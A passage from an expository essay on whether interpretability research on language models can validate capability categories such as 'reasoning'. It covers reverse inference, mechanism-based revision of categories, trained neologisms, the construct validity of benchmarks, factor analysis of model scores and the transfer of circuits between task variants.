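80 / (80 + 30) ≈ 73 per cent.

If only one case in ten involves emotion, the same activity raises the probability of emotion from 10 per cent to 23 per cent. Activity in a more selective region would be stronger evidence. If half the cases involved emotion and the region were active in only 5 per cent of the others, its activity would raise the probability from 50 per cent to 94 per cent.

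An interpretability researcher makes a reverse inference when she sees an active "deception" feature and concludes that the model is deceiving someone. To judge that inference, she needs to know how common deception is and how often the feature is active when the model is doing something else, such as summarising a spy novel. But to measure how common deception is, she has to sort cases into deceptive and honest ones. That sorting already relies on the category, so she can't use better statistics to test whether "deception" is a good category.

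### Letting mechanisms correct the categories

Moderate revisionists want capability categories and accounts of mechanisms to be revised in light of each other. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how scientists who look for a mechanism may end up redescribing what they set out to explain, a process the book calls reconstituting the phenomenon. In genetics, for example, researchers began by asking how a gene produces a visible trait such as eye colour, but found the question easier to answer for the enzymes that make the pigments.

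The philosopher Carl Craver states a rule for revising categories. If two mechanisms explain a single category, researchers should split it, and if one mechanism explains two categories, they should merge them. The rule rests on the view that a scientific kind is a cluster of properties that a mechanism keeps together, and that this mechanism is why we can expect new members of the kind to resemble known ones.

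Memory is a plausible case for splitting a category. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of events, but he got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, though he didn't remember practising. Psychologists now separate memory for events from memory for skills. There may also be a case for merging memory for events with imagination, since some patients with similar damage have trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones.

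A rule that split a category whenever its realisers differed would split even money. It seems better to split a category only where generalisations about one realiser fail to hold for another, as happened with memory in the case of the patient H.M.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers break its behaviour down, find the parts responsible, and then rebuild the system from those parts to check their account. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves. Olah's team traced the connections back through earlier layers and found that the network builds lines from simple edge detectors, then curves from lines. Tests with artificial images showed that the neurons respond to curves of any colour, rather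 than to particular curved objects. One member of the team then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded much as the original did.

This left the category "curve" unchanged, but geometry had already defined it. Kästner and Crook expect that researchers will sometimes lack the right concept, and reply that researchers can invent one. They cite Schubert and colleagues, who described "high-low frequency detectors" in the same network. These neurons respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Few people would have thought to look for them, but the description is easy to follow.

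Theory can also correct our understanding of mechanisms. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but understood what each part contributed only after someone proposed the steps the processing might involve. Behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms as well. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because two algorithms that succeed on the same problems may fail on different ones.

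### Circular or merely iterative

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver sees a difficulty in his own approach, arguing that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind. To apply this approach, we have to count mechanisms, which requires deciding where each one begins and ends.

Suppose that a language model uses different components to read syllogisms and word problems, but the same components to draw the conclusion. A researcher who wants to explain how the model draws conclusions will count one mechanism and put both tasks in one category. Her colleague, who agrees with her on every fact about the network, wants to explain why rewording lowers the model's score on word problems but not on syllogisms. He will include the components that read the question, count two mechanisms, and split the category.

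The answer isn't arbitrary, because once a researcher has decided what to explain, experiments can show which components matter to it. This is acceptable to Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and to anyone who needs a category for a single purpose. It is less acceptable to a moderate revisionist who hoped to use mechanisms to decide what counts as "reasoning".

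The procedure may also be circular. The article *Language and/or memory* describes an "operationalization problem" that Francken, Slors and Craver raised for neuroscience. They argued that researchers can observe a capacity only through tasks, so researchers have no independent way to check that a task measures it. Using the brain to decide which tasks belong together doesn't provide an independent check, because researchers use the same tasks to find the relevant parts of the brain.

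For example, a researcher might find attention heads whose removal lowers a model's scores on seven of ten reasoning tests, and conclude that the other three never measured reasoning. The remaining tests would all depend on those heads, but only because she had discarded the tests that didn't. She would get the same result if the heads merely detected exam questions.

Her procedure is iterative rather than circular if the revised category leads to new predictions that could fail. She might predict that training the model on one of the seven tests will improve its scores on the other six but not on the three she discarded. She could also ask a colleague who knows nothing about the heads to write more tests that fit the new definition, then check whether those tests depend on the heads too. If the predictions fail, she has to revise the category again, but if they succeed, she has learned something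 that she didn't build into the category.

Starting from the network without any psychological categories doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still choose which components to examine and which behaviours to record, as Vilas and colleagues note. In neuroscience, projects to map the brain's connections in detail were supposed to reveal how it produces thought, but critics say they delivered far less than they promised.

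### A neuroscience of Kant's psychology

Even an iterative procedure might only refine a bad set of categories. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, the philosopher Bryce Gessell imagines a neuroscientist who secretly believes that Immanuel Kant described the mind correctly in the 1780s. Hermann scans people while they reflect on propositions, and finds regions that are active whenever they make a judgement, and smaller areas for the logical forms of judgement that Kant distinguished. When his colleagues demand behavioural evidence, he produces it. They don't want to give a Kantian a permanent job, but they can't name a standard that their work meets and his doesn't.

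Gessell thinks that a real Hermann would succeed, because brains are active during every task and a search for the correlates of almost any category will find some. Phrenologists, who divided the mind into faculties such as "veneration", would have found correlates for these too with brain scanners. More evidence of the same type wouldn't help, which is why he distinguishes his problem from reverse inference.

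Gessell also does not think that researchers can avoid the problem by letting the data supply the categories. Shaojie Chen and colleagues found four networks in scans of resting brains without using any psychological terms, but then named them "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual", which are labels from earlier psychology. Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty, since people name the directions that the method finds. Gessell concludes that we should treat psychological categories as instruments, chosen to suit our purposes, and stop asking which set is true.

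The parable makes a strong case that correlates alone never show a category to be valid. It is less persuasive about evidence in general, because Gessell stipulates that Hermann's behavioural results are as good as everyone else's. Some real categories have done worse in experiments. The phrenologists placed sexual desire in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, but when the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed the cerebellum from animals in the 1820s, they lost the ability to coordinate their movements. Researchers can use such experiments to compare sets of categories. If two incompatible sets ever did equally well in all of them, instrumentalism would be a sensible response.

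Two preprints show why the comparison matters for language models. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) relates cognitive capabilities to "parcels" inside models and links those parcels to activity in the human brain. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) searches models for the components of a complex emotion, including "superiority" and "relevance". In every model studied, relevance gained weight relative to superiority through the middle and later layers, and interventions gave results consistent with this pattern.

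Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but Hermann could have intervened too. To answer Gessell, researchers would have to repeat the analysis with ingredients from a rival theory of emotion, and perhaps some deliberately silly ones, and show that these predicted the models' behaviour less well than the original ones.

### Classifying capacities by how they develop

In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu want to classify mental capacities by homology, a concept from evolutionary biology. A bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous because they are versions of the same structure inherited from a common ancestor, although their uses differ. An insect's wing is not homologous to a bat's because it has a separate origin, even though both are used for flying. Under this classification, two species share a mental capacity only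 if they have versions of it inherited from a common ancestor.

One proposal for telling when a capacity has stayed the same over millions of years borrows the idea of a character identity mechanism, a process in an organism's development that produces a trait and keeps it recognisable across generations. The process must be necessary for the trait, with no other process doing the same job, and evolution tends to conserve it. On this proposal, two capacities are the same if the same developmental mechanism produces them.

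Birdsong and human syntax are the test case. Human sentences can express indefinitely many new meanings, whereas birdsong is more limited and tied to particular situations. But young birds have to hear adults sing, as infants have to hear speech, and both practise before they master the skill. Some of the neurons that songbirds need for learning also resemble cell types in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu don't claim that these similarities make birdsong and syntax one capacity. To show that, researchers would first have to find all the necessary parts of both developmental mechanisms.

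Language models have no biological ancestors, but they develop during training. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a 2022 finding by Olsson and colleagues about induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text. These heads form during a sudden change early in training, when the model also gets much better at learning from its prompt. One could propose that two models share a capacity if the same process in training produces it in both. Researchers could test this more directly than biologists can, at least in small models, by removing training data or changing the architecture, then retraining the model and checking whether the capacity still appears.

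The analogy has limits. Natural selection may conserve a developmental mechanism because many other traits depend on it, but engineers can change an architecture or a training method whenever they like. Models further trained from the same original model are more like relatives, and homology could be a good way to classify what they inherit.

Krickel and Goddu's criterion, which classifies capacities by their origin, would be a poor basis for applying human categories to models. A child and a language model didn't inherit reasoning from a common ancestor, and as far as anyone knows they don't acquire it by the same process. By this criterion, they would probably have different capacities even if they gave the same answers to every question. That might be a useful warning against expecting them to fail in the same ways. But biologists also group bat wings with insect wings when they study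 flight, because the same laws of aerodynamics apply to both. If similar generalisations hold for people and models that solve the same problems, a category based on function will still be useful alongside one based on origin.

### New words for machine concepts

A more radical proposal is to stop describing models in existing terms. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines use different concepts to make sense of the world. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment*ₘ*, with *m* for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. They think that researchers are too ready to see familiar concepts in a network, and that an unfamiliar name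 would make them more careful.

They also think a useful new word should be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of every chair at a table would be too specific to reuse, and "thing" is too general to tell anyone much. They compare the first to a complete low-level account of a network and the second to a test that records only its outputs. People could combine useful new words with ordinary language, as they combine "house" with other words in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

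Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word in three steps:

1. They add a token *w* to the vocabulary, with a new vector *E_w*.
2. They collect prompts that contain the token, such as "Give me a *w* answer". Each prompt *x* comes with a preferred response *y_c* and a rejected one *y_r*.
3. They adjust *E_w* to minimise the average of a loss *L*(*x*, *y_c*, *y_r*), which falls as the preferred responses become more likely relative to the rejected ones. All the model's other weights stay fixed.

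The word gets its meaning from the difference between the two sets of responses, and the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

When researchers asked Gemma, a small Google model, for a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Random guessing finds a chosen number within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time, but Gemma would find it only about 20 per cent of the time, even in a hundred attempts. The researchers then trained a new word to mean "varied", and Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the prompt included it.

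This gave the model a word for a human concept. To get a word for one of the model's own concepts, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained good*ₘ* on the difference between those with the highest and lowest scores. Responses to "extremely good*ₘ*" averaged 3.8 out of 5, and responses to "extremely not good*ₘ*" averaged 3.2. Many of the lowest-scoring responses were refusals, so the word helped show something about which responses Gemma rates as bad. However, the difference in scores is modest, and people could describe what they learned from the word in ordinary English.

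A larger test followed later that year. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples,

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

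The average was 92 per cent. The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, had a second model summarise the replies, and used the summary in a prompt in place of the word. These descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, which suggests that the model could often put what it had learned into English.

Single-word synonyms worked less well. Oddly, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that the researchers had trained it to associate with "single-sentence". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened answers from Gemini, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the new word, and the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is good evidence that models can associate an English word with something that people don't, and therefore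 that using familiar words for what happens inside a model can mislead.

The evidence that people need new words is weaker. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared trained words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For answers that suit young children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7 per cent compared with 69.2 per cent for the new word. People already have both concepts, so an instruction was likely to do well. The proposal needs a test on a concept that nobody can yet describe, but researchers would then have no instruction to compare the new word with.

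A trained word can also be useful without being informative. Someone who types "Give me a good*ₘ* answer" can get what she wants without knowing what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, but they reply that people can learn new concepts that are close enough to what they already know. Their best example is a study by Schut and colleagues, who found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond human play and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

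The grandmasters had spent their lives studying chess and could check a new idea by playing it out on a board. A hospital manager deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has no comparable way to test a new concept. If researchers tell her that the diagnosis depended on a concept with an invented name, they will have to explain it in words she knows or show her enough examples to learn from. The new word could still help researchers talk among themselves without assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. To help the manager, they would also have to explain what the concept lets her predict about the next patient.

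## Do the tests measure the capabilities they name?

If a reasoning benchmark mostly rewards careful reading, its scores will mislead people whether evaluators call the capability "reasoning" or invent a new word for it. Realists, revisionists and defenders of the behavioural view all rely on benchmark scores, so they all need to know how well the benchmarks are made.

### How benchmark makers define and sample

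Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A small language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones, then 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how its makers scored the answers and what they concluded.

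The reviewers found a definition of the target phenomenon in 78.2 per cent of the papers. They judged about half of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (The main figure is 47.8 per cent, but the appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones.) In 61.2 per cent of the papers, the phenomenon combined several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, might include working out what a user wants and writing output in a fixed structure. A single overall score doesn't show which of these a model lacks.

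Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set. Another 12.3 per cent relied entirely on convenience sampling, using whatever data was easy to get. Sampling matters for tests such as the AIME, an American mathematics exam. Candidates can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

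Of the papers, 16.0 per cent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Suppose two models score 82 and 80 per cent on a benchmark of 500 items. If we treat their answers as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the first model's lead could easily be luck. About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2 per cent compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, which is necessary for checking convergent validity.

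These percentages are not very reliable. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and they agreed on whether the phenomenon had a definition only 53.7 per cent of the time, when tossing coins would have given 50 per cent. They agreed on whether the definition was contested 48.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was much higher on factual questions, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available, and averaged 68.1 per cent across all questions. The review is therefore good evidence that many benchmarks have serious weaknesses, but not of exactly how many. If two experts can't agree on whether a paper defines its target, that paper will also be little help to someone deciding which behaviour a mechanism has to explain.

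Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to test, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, check whether items have appeared in training data, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. The recommendation to measure only the chosen phenomenon is especially useful for interpretability. If a reasoning test requires world knowledge, for example, evaluators should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. If the test requires a strict answer format, they should let the model try again when only the format is wrong.

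### What scores should look like if tests share a cause

Even well-written items can't establish that several benchmarks measure the same capability. For that, evaluators need scores from many models and a prediction of how the scores should be related. Psychologists get such predictions from the latent factor model. For one test and one capability, it is

score = loading × capability + error,

or *x* = *λf* + *e*. Here *f* is how much of the capability a language model has, which nobody can observe directly. The loading *λ* is how strongly the test responds to the capability, and *e* covers everything else that affects the score, such as a confusingly worded instruction. With several tests and capabilities, the equation becomes **x** = *L***f** + **e**, where **x** lists the scores, **f** lists the capabilities, and *L* is a table with a loading for every pairing of the two. *From Benchmarks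 to Skills* (2025) treats the tasks as items on a questionnaire and the language models as the people who fill it in, but stresses that this analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive.

Suppose that all scores and capabilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the errors are independent. The correlation between two tests of the same capability is then the product of their loadings. If two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their correlation should be 0.72, which is the convergent pattern. If a geography test has a loading of 0.8 on a different capability, and the two capabilities have a correlation of 0.3, its correlation with the first mathematics test should be only 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22, which is the discriminant pattern. If geography scores correlated with mathematics scores as strongly as the mathematics scores correlated with each other, evaluators would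 have no reason to talk about mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

In practice, researchers have only the scores and must estimate the loadings from them. They can learn which scores vary together this way, but not why. If both mathematics tests were multiple-choice and the geography test wasn't, skill at multiple-choice questions could produce the same pattern of correlations as mathematical ability.

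### A general ability or the size of the model

Researchers who apply factor analysis to language models' test scores often find that one factor accounts for most of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor stronger than the one psychologists usually find in people. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were too similar to one another. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a general factor, but reports some remaining correlations that depend on subject matter. For example, scores on GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of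 knowledge, were more closely related than the general factor could explain, probably because MMLU includes science and mathematics questions.

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a factor model that omits size will produce a factor that tracks it, and researchers may mistake that factor for a capability. Psychologists don't have this problem because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

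Kearns argues that computer scientists make a different mistake. They have long used scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues extended these by first summarising benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. Kearns points out that this amounts to a factor model with the error *e* set to zero. Any effect of a badly worded benchmark is then included in the estimates of capability.

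Kearns combines the two approaches. In the combined model, each capability depends on size, and each score depends on the capabilities plus an error:

*f*ₖ = *w*ₖ log *n* + *ε*ₖ and **x** = *L***f** + **e**.

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w*ₖ is how strongly size affects capability *k*, and *ε*ₖ is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing and levels off at 100 per cent.

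The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results, and covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects, the second for those such as sarcasm and common-sense causal judgement, and the third for following a situation through several steps.

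Taking size into account may not be what made the general factor disappear, because the S-shaped curve alone was enough to split the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted a version with the curve but without size, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, although it slightly worsened the overall fit.

Kearns also tested how well the combined model could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task.

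A factor that correlates with model size isn't necessarily just a proxy for size. Older children do better than younger ones on most tests because their abilities improve as they grow up, not because the tests measure age. Larger models might likewise have more of some general ability. In the ordinary factor model, size explained about 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor, so training data and methods could still explain much of the variation. Kearns makes no causal claim, and suggests that interpretability researchers could look for causes by intervening on circuits.

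The warning about size still matters to anyone who, like Freiesleben, checks correlations against a nomological network. An evaluator who finds the expected correlations should test whether they hold among models of the same size.

### Agreement that comes from the format

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant patterns in a wider set of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight that barely distinguished the models or gave unreliable rankings. They then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure.

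Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, as convergent validity requires. But their rankings agreed about as closely with those from knowledge benchmarks, so the tests didn't distinguish reasoning from knowledge. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing missing information.

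Desai and colleagues also compared how well a shared concept and a shared format predict agreement between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key, and free answers marked by another language model. A shared concept and a shared format both predicted closer agreement, but the coefficient for format was twice as large (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

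The method can separate some concepts. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they answered harmless ones, and the two types of benchmark were easy to tell apart. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. Reasoning and knowledge scores might separate once that effect is removed. Alternatively, the two abilities might really be correlated in current models, in which case the tests could be valid.

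### How a fault in a test reaches a circuit

A hypothetical example illustrates what such faults mean for interpretability. A multiple-choice "reasoning" benchmark has 1,000 items, and in 600 of them the correct option happens to be the longest. A model gets all 600 right by choosing the longest option, and gets 200 of the other 400 right in some other way. Its developers report a reasoning score of 80 per cent.

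A researcher then looks for the model's reasoning circuit:

1. She takes the 800 items that the model got right as her examples of successful reasoning.
2. She finds a group of attention heads that compare the lengths of the options. She keeps these heads running and replaces the other activations with values from a reference run.
3. The circuit chooses the longest option every time, so it gets 600 of the 800 items right. She reports that it reproduces 75 per cent of the model's successes.
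4. She switches the heads off in the full model and its score falls sharply, so she adds that the circuit is necessary for good performance.

Her experiments are sound, and the heads do cause three-quarters of the model's correct answers. But the heads don't implement the capability the benchmark is named after. If the model reasons at all, it probably does so on the other 200 items, which she has left unexplained. She wouldn't find the missing 25 per cent suspicious, since circuits rarely reproduce everything a model does. If she added components until the circuit reproduced all 800 answers, she would have two mechanisms under one label.

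The findings about format make this example more plausible, although Desai and colleagues compared rankings of models and did not look for cues in individual items. To find such a cue, a researcher needs to know which items a model passed as well as its total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of item-level data worsens benchmarks' validity problems.

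The researcher could also have caught the mistake by choosing a better pair of prompts for activation patching, which compares prompts that differ in one respect. If she changed only a premise, so that a different option became correct, the longest option would stay the same. Patching the length-comparing heads would then not change the answer, and she would have to look elsewhere for the mechanism. But to choose that pair, she has to know that reasoning depends on the premises and not on the length of the options.

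Interpretability research can expose a test's faults as well as inherit them. If the researcher had checked what the heads responded to before naming them, she would have found that they compared the lengths of the options, and she could have warned the benchmark's makers. This fault would be easy to recognize because choosing the longest option is not reasoning. It would be harder to recognize a fault if the heads responded to words shared by the question and the option, since noticing such connections is sometimes part of reasoning.

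### Models that may not be trying to answer

The model in this example was at least choosing answers to the questions, but some models may not even do that. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which turns it into an instruct model, the type used in most chatbots.

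Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't assume a base model is trying to answer correctly. It continues a text in a statistically likely way, and the likely continuation may be wrong. Textbooks, for example, sometimes present a wrong answer to explain a common mistake. After a multiple-choice question, a base model might therefore write "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A scoring program that reads only the letter would count this as a failure of reasoning.

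A base model might also reach valid conclusions without using logic. Chan and colleagues describe how two mechanisms from earlier interpretability research could do this. The first favours a name that hasn't been repeated, such as "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The second, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

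Suppose a model has only these two mechanisms, and its prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The first mechanism picks "Sam" because the prompt repeats Ann's name, and the second adds "made dinner". The conclusion is valid. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

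Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 prompts of each type. Most of the models usually gave the conclusion that copying would produce, whether or not it was valid. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't examine the mechanisms inside these models. People often make the same mistake with "if" statements, so a system that reasoned badly could give the same answers. They also tested no instruct models, so the experiment doesn't show whether further training changes the pattern.

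The objection matters for interpretability because all five studies of reasoning circuits that Chan and colleagues list used only base models. One of them, by Kim and colleagues, used syllogisms of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is "C", but C is also the only letter that the prompt doesn't repeat. A mechanism that picked out unrepeated items would give the right answer without doing any logic. Changing the second premise to "All C are B" could test for this, because C is still the only unrepeated letter but "all A are C" no longer follows.

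Chan and colleagues rightly conclude that we can't assume instruct models use the mechanisms found in base models, but their argument doesn't show that base models lack mechanisms for reasoning. A model will predict the next line of a proof better if it can work out what follows from the previous lines, so training on prediction could produce a procedure for valid inference. They accept that the training text contains plenty of correct reasoning, but argue that a base model's training doesn't consistently favour correct answers because nobody has removed the incorrect reasoning.

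A circuit that draws valid inferences could therefore exist in a base model, even if the model doesn't always use it. Researchers can test whether the circuit survives further training by repeating their patching experiments on the model's instruct version. They should be more cautious when interpreting failures, since a base model may give a wrong answer only because it was continuing a different sort of text. Chan and colleagues say that some techniques can make base models follow instructions, which would reduce this problem, but that researchers have to check that the techniques worked.

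### Keeping the conclusion as narrow as the task

Many interpretability researchers could reply that they avoid these problems by studying narrow tasks with exact definitions and undisputed answers, such as finding the remainder when 150 is divided by 113 or choosing whether "keys" takes "is" or "are". For these tasks, a researcher can generate as many items as she likes, sample them at random and mark every answer without relying on a contested concept. It doesn't matter whether a base model is trying to be correct, because she only wants to explain how it produces a particular output.

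This is a good reply as long as the conclusion is about the same task. But even a modest label can overstate what a mechanism does. The mechanism that completes the sentence about John and Mary is called the "indirect object identification" circuit, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". As Chan and colleagues describe it, though, the circuit finds a name that hasn't been repeated. In their example about lunch and dinner, it would select "Sam", even though Sam is the subject of his clause. "Finds the unrepeated name" is therefore a safer label than "identifies indirect objects", and "understands who received the bottle" would need much more evidence.

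Likewise, a circuit that explained a model's answers to GSM8K would be a mechanism for solving school math problems, but not necessarily for logical reasoning.

Narrow claims are of limited interest, because hardly anyone outside the field wants to know how a model completes one type of sentence. Kearns remarks that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A researcher who wants to make a broader claim could use a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed for psychological tests in 1959, which measures each of several traits by each of several methods. She might give a model syllogisms and spelling questions, each in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. If her circuit contributes to reasoning, switching it off should lower the syllogism scores in both forms without changing the spelling scores. The heads that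 compare the lengths of options would fail this test, because switching them off couldn't affect the free-answer syllogisms but might well lower the score on multiple-choice spelling.

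## Does one capability correspond to one mechanism?

A researcher has to find a reasoning circuit before she can switch it off and see which scores fall. She also has to decide whether the circuit she finds with syllogisms is the same one she finds with word problems. In 2026, several groups studied versions of this problem using much simpler tasks, and their answers depend partly on how they searched for circuits.

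### How researchers find and compare circuits

Most searches treat a model as a set of components joined by edges, where each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges on this description, and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a million. A typical search has four steps:

1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If she changes the second "John" to a new name, nothing in the prompt favours Mary over John any longer.
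2. She estimates how much each edge matters to the answer. She could patch the edges one at a time, but this takes a separate run for each. A quicker approximation multiplies the difference between an edge's values on the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes with that value.
3. She averages these estimates over all the prompts and keeps the highest-ranking edges up to a limit, such as 5 per cent of the total.
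4. She gives all the other edges their values from the altered prompts and calculates the circuit's faithfulness,

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is how much more weight the model gives the right answer than a wrong one. *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with altered values on every edge. If *m* is 4 for *G*, 3 for *C* and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some of the discarded edges may have been lowering *m*.

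Averaging over the prompts assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a case where it doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit from addition problems scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on "entity binding", where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one. A circuit from the box questions scored 0.60 on those and 0.12 on addition, so the model doesn't use the same few edges for both tasks. Yet when they searched an even mix of addition and box questions, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Most of its edges came from only one of the two original circuits.

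This didn't happen with every pair of tasks when they used a cruder approximation in step 2. But it still shows that a highly faithful circuit can contain two separate mechanisms. Finding a faithful circuit for a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore not yet a reason to think that the model reasons in one way.

Researchers commonly compare circuits in two ways. One is transfer, which tests a circuit found on one set of prompts on a second set and compares its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on the second set. The other is overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random selections of 5 per cent of the edges have an overlap of about 0.026. Circuits that Rai and colleagues found on separate halves of a single dataset had an overlap of only 0.58, so two searches for the same mechanism can easily return circuits that differ in many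 edges.

### When a small change in the task needs a different circuit

Rai and colleagues then looked for several mechanisms within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John (indirect object identification), answering questions about boxes, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants added a third person or a third number. Others wrote a sum in words, called the people "Person X" and "Person Y", or changed which of eight boxes the question was about.

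The researchers compared only variants of the same task that differed in one respect, and only in models that could do the task, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a transfer as a failure if one variant's circuit performed worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

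| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Box questions | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

At least one circuit failed in 93 of the 136 pairs, or about two-thirds. Counting each direction separately, 100 of the 272 transfers failed.

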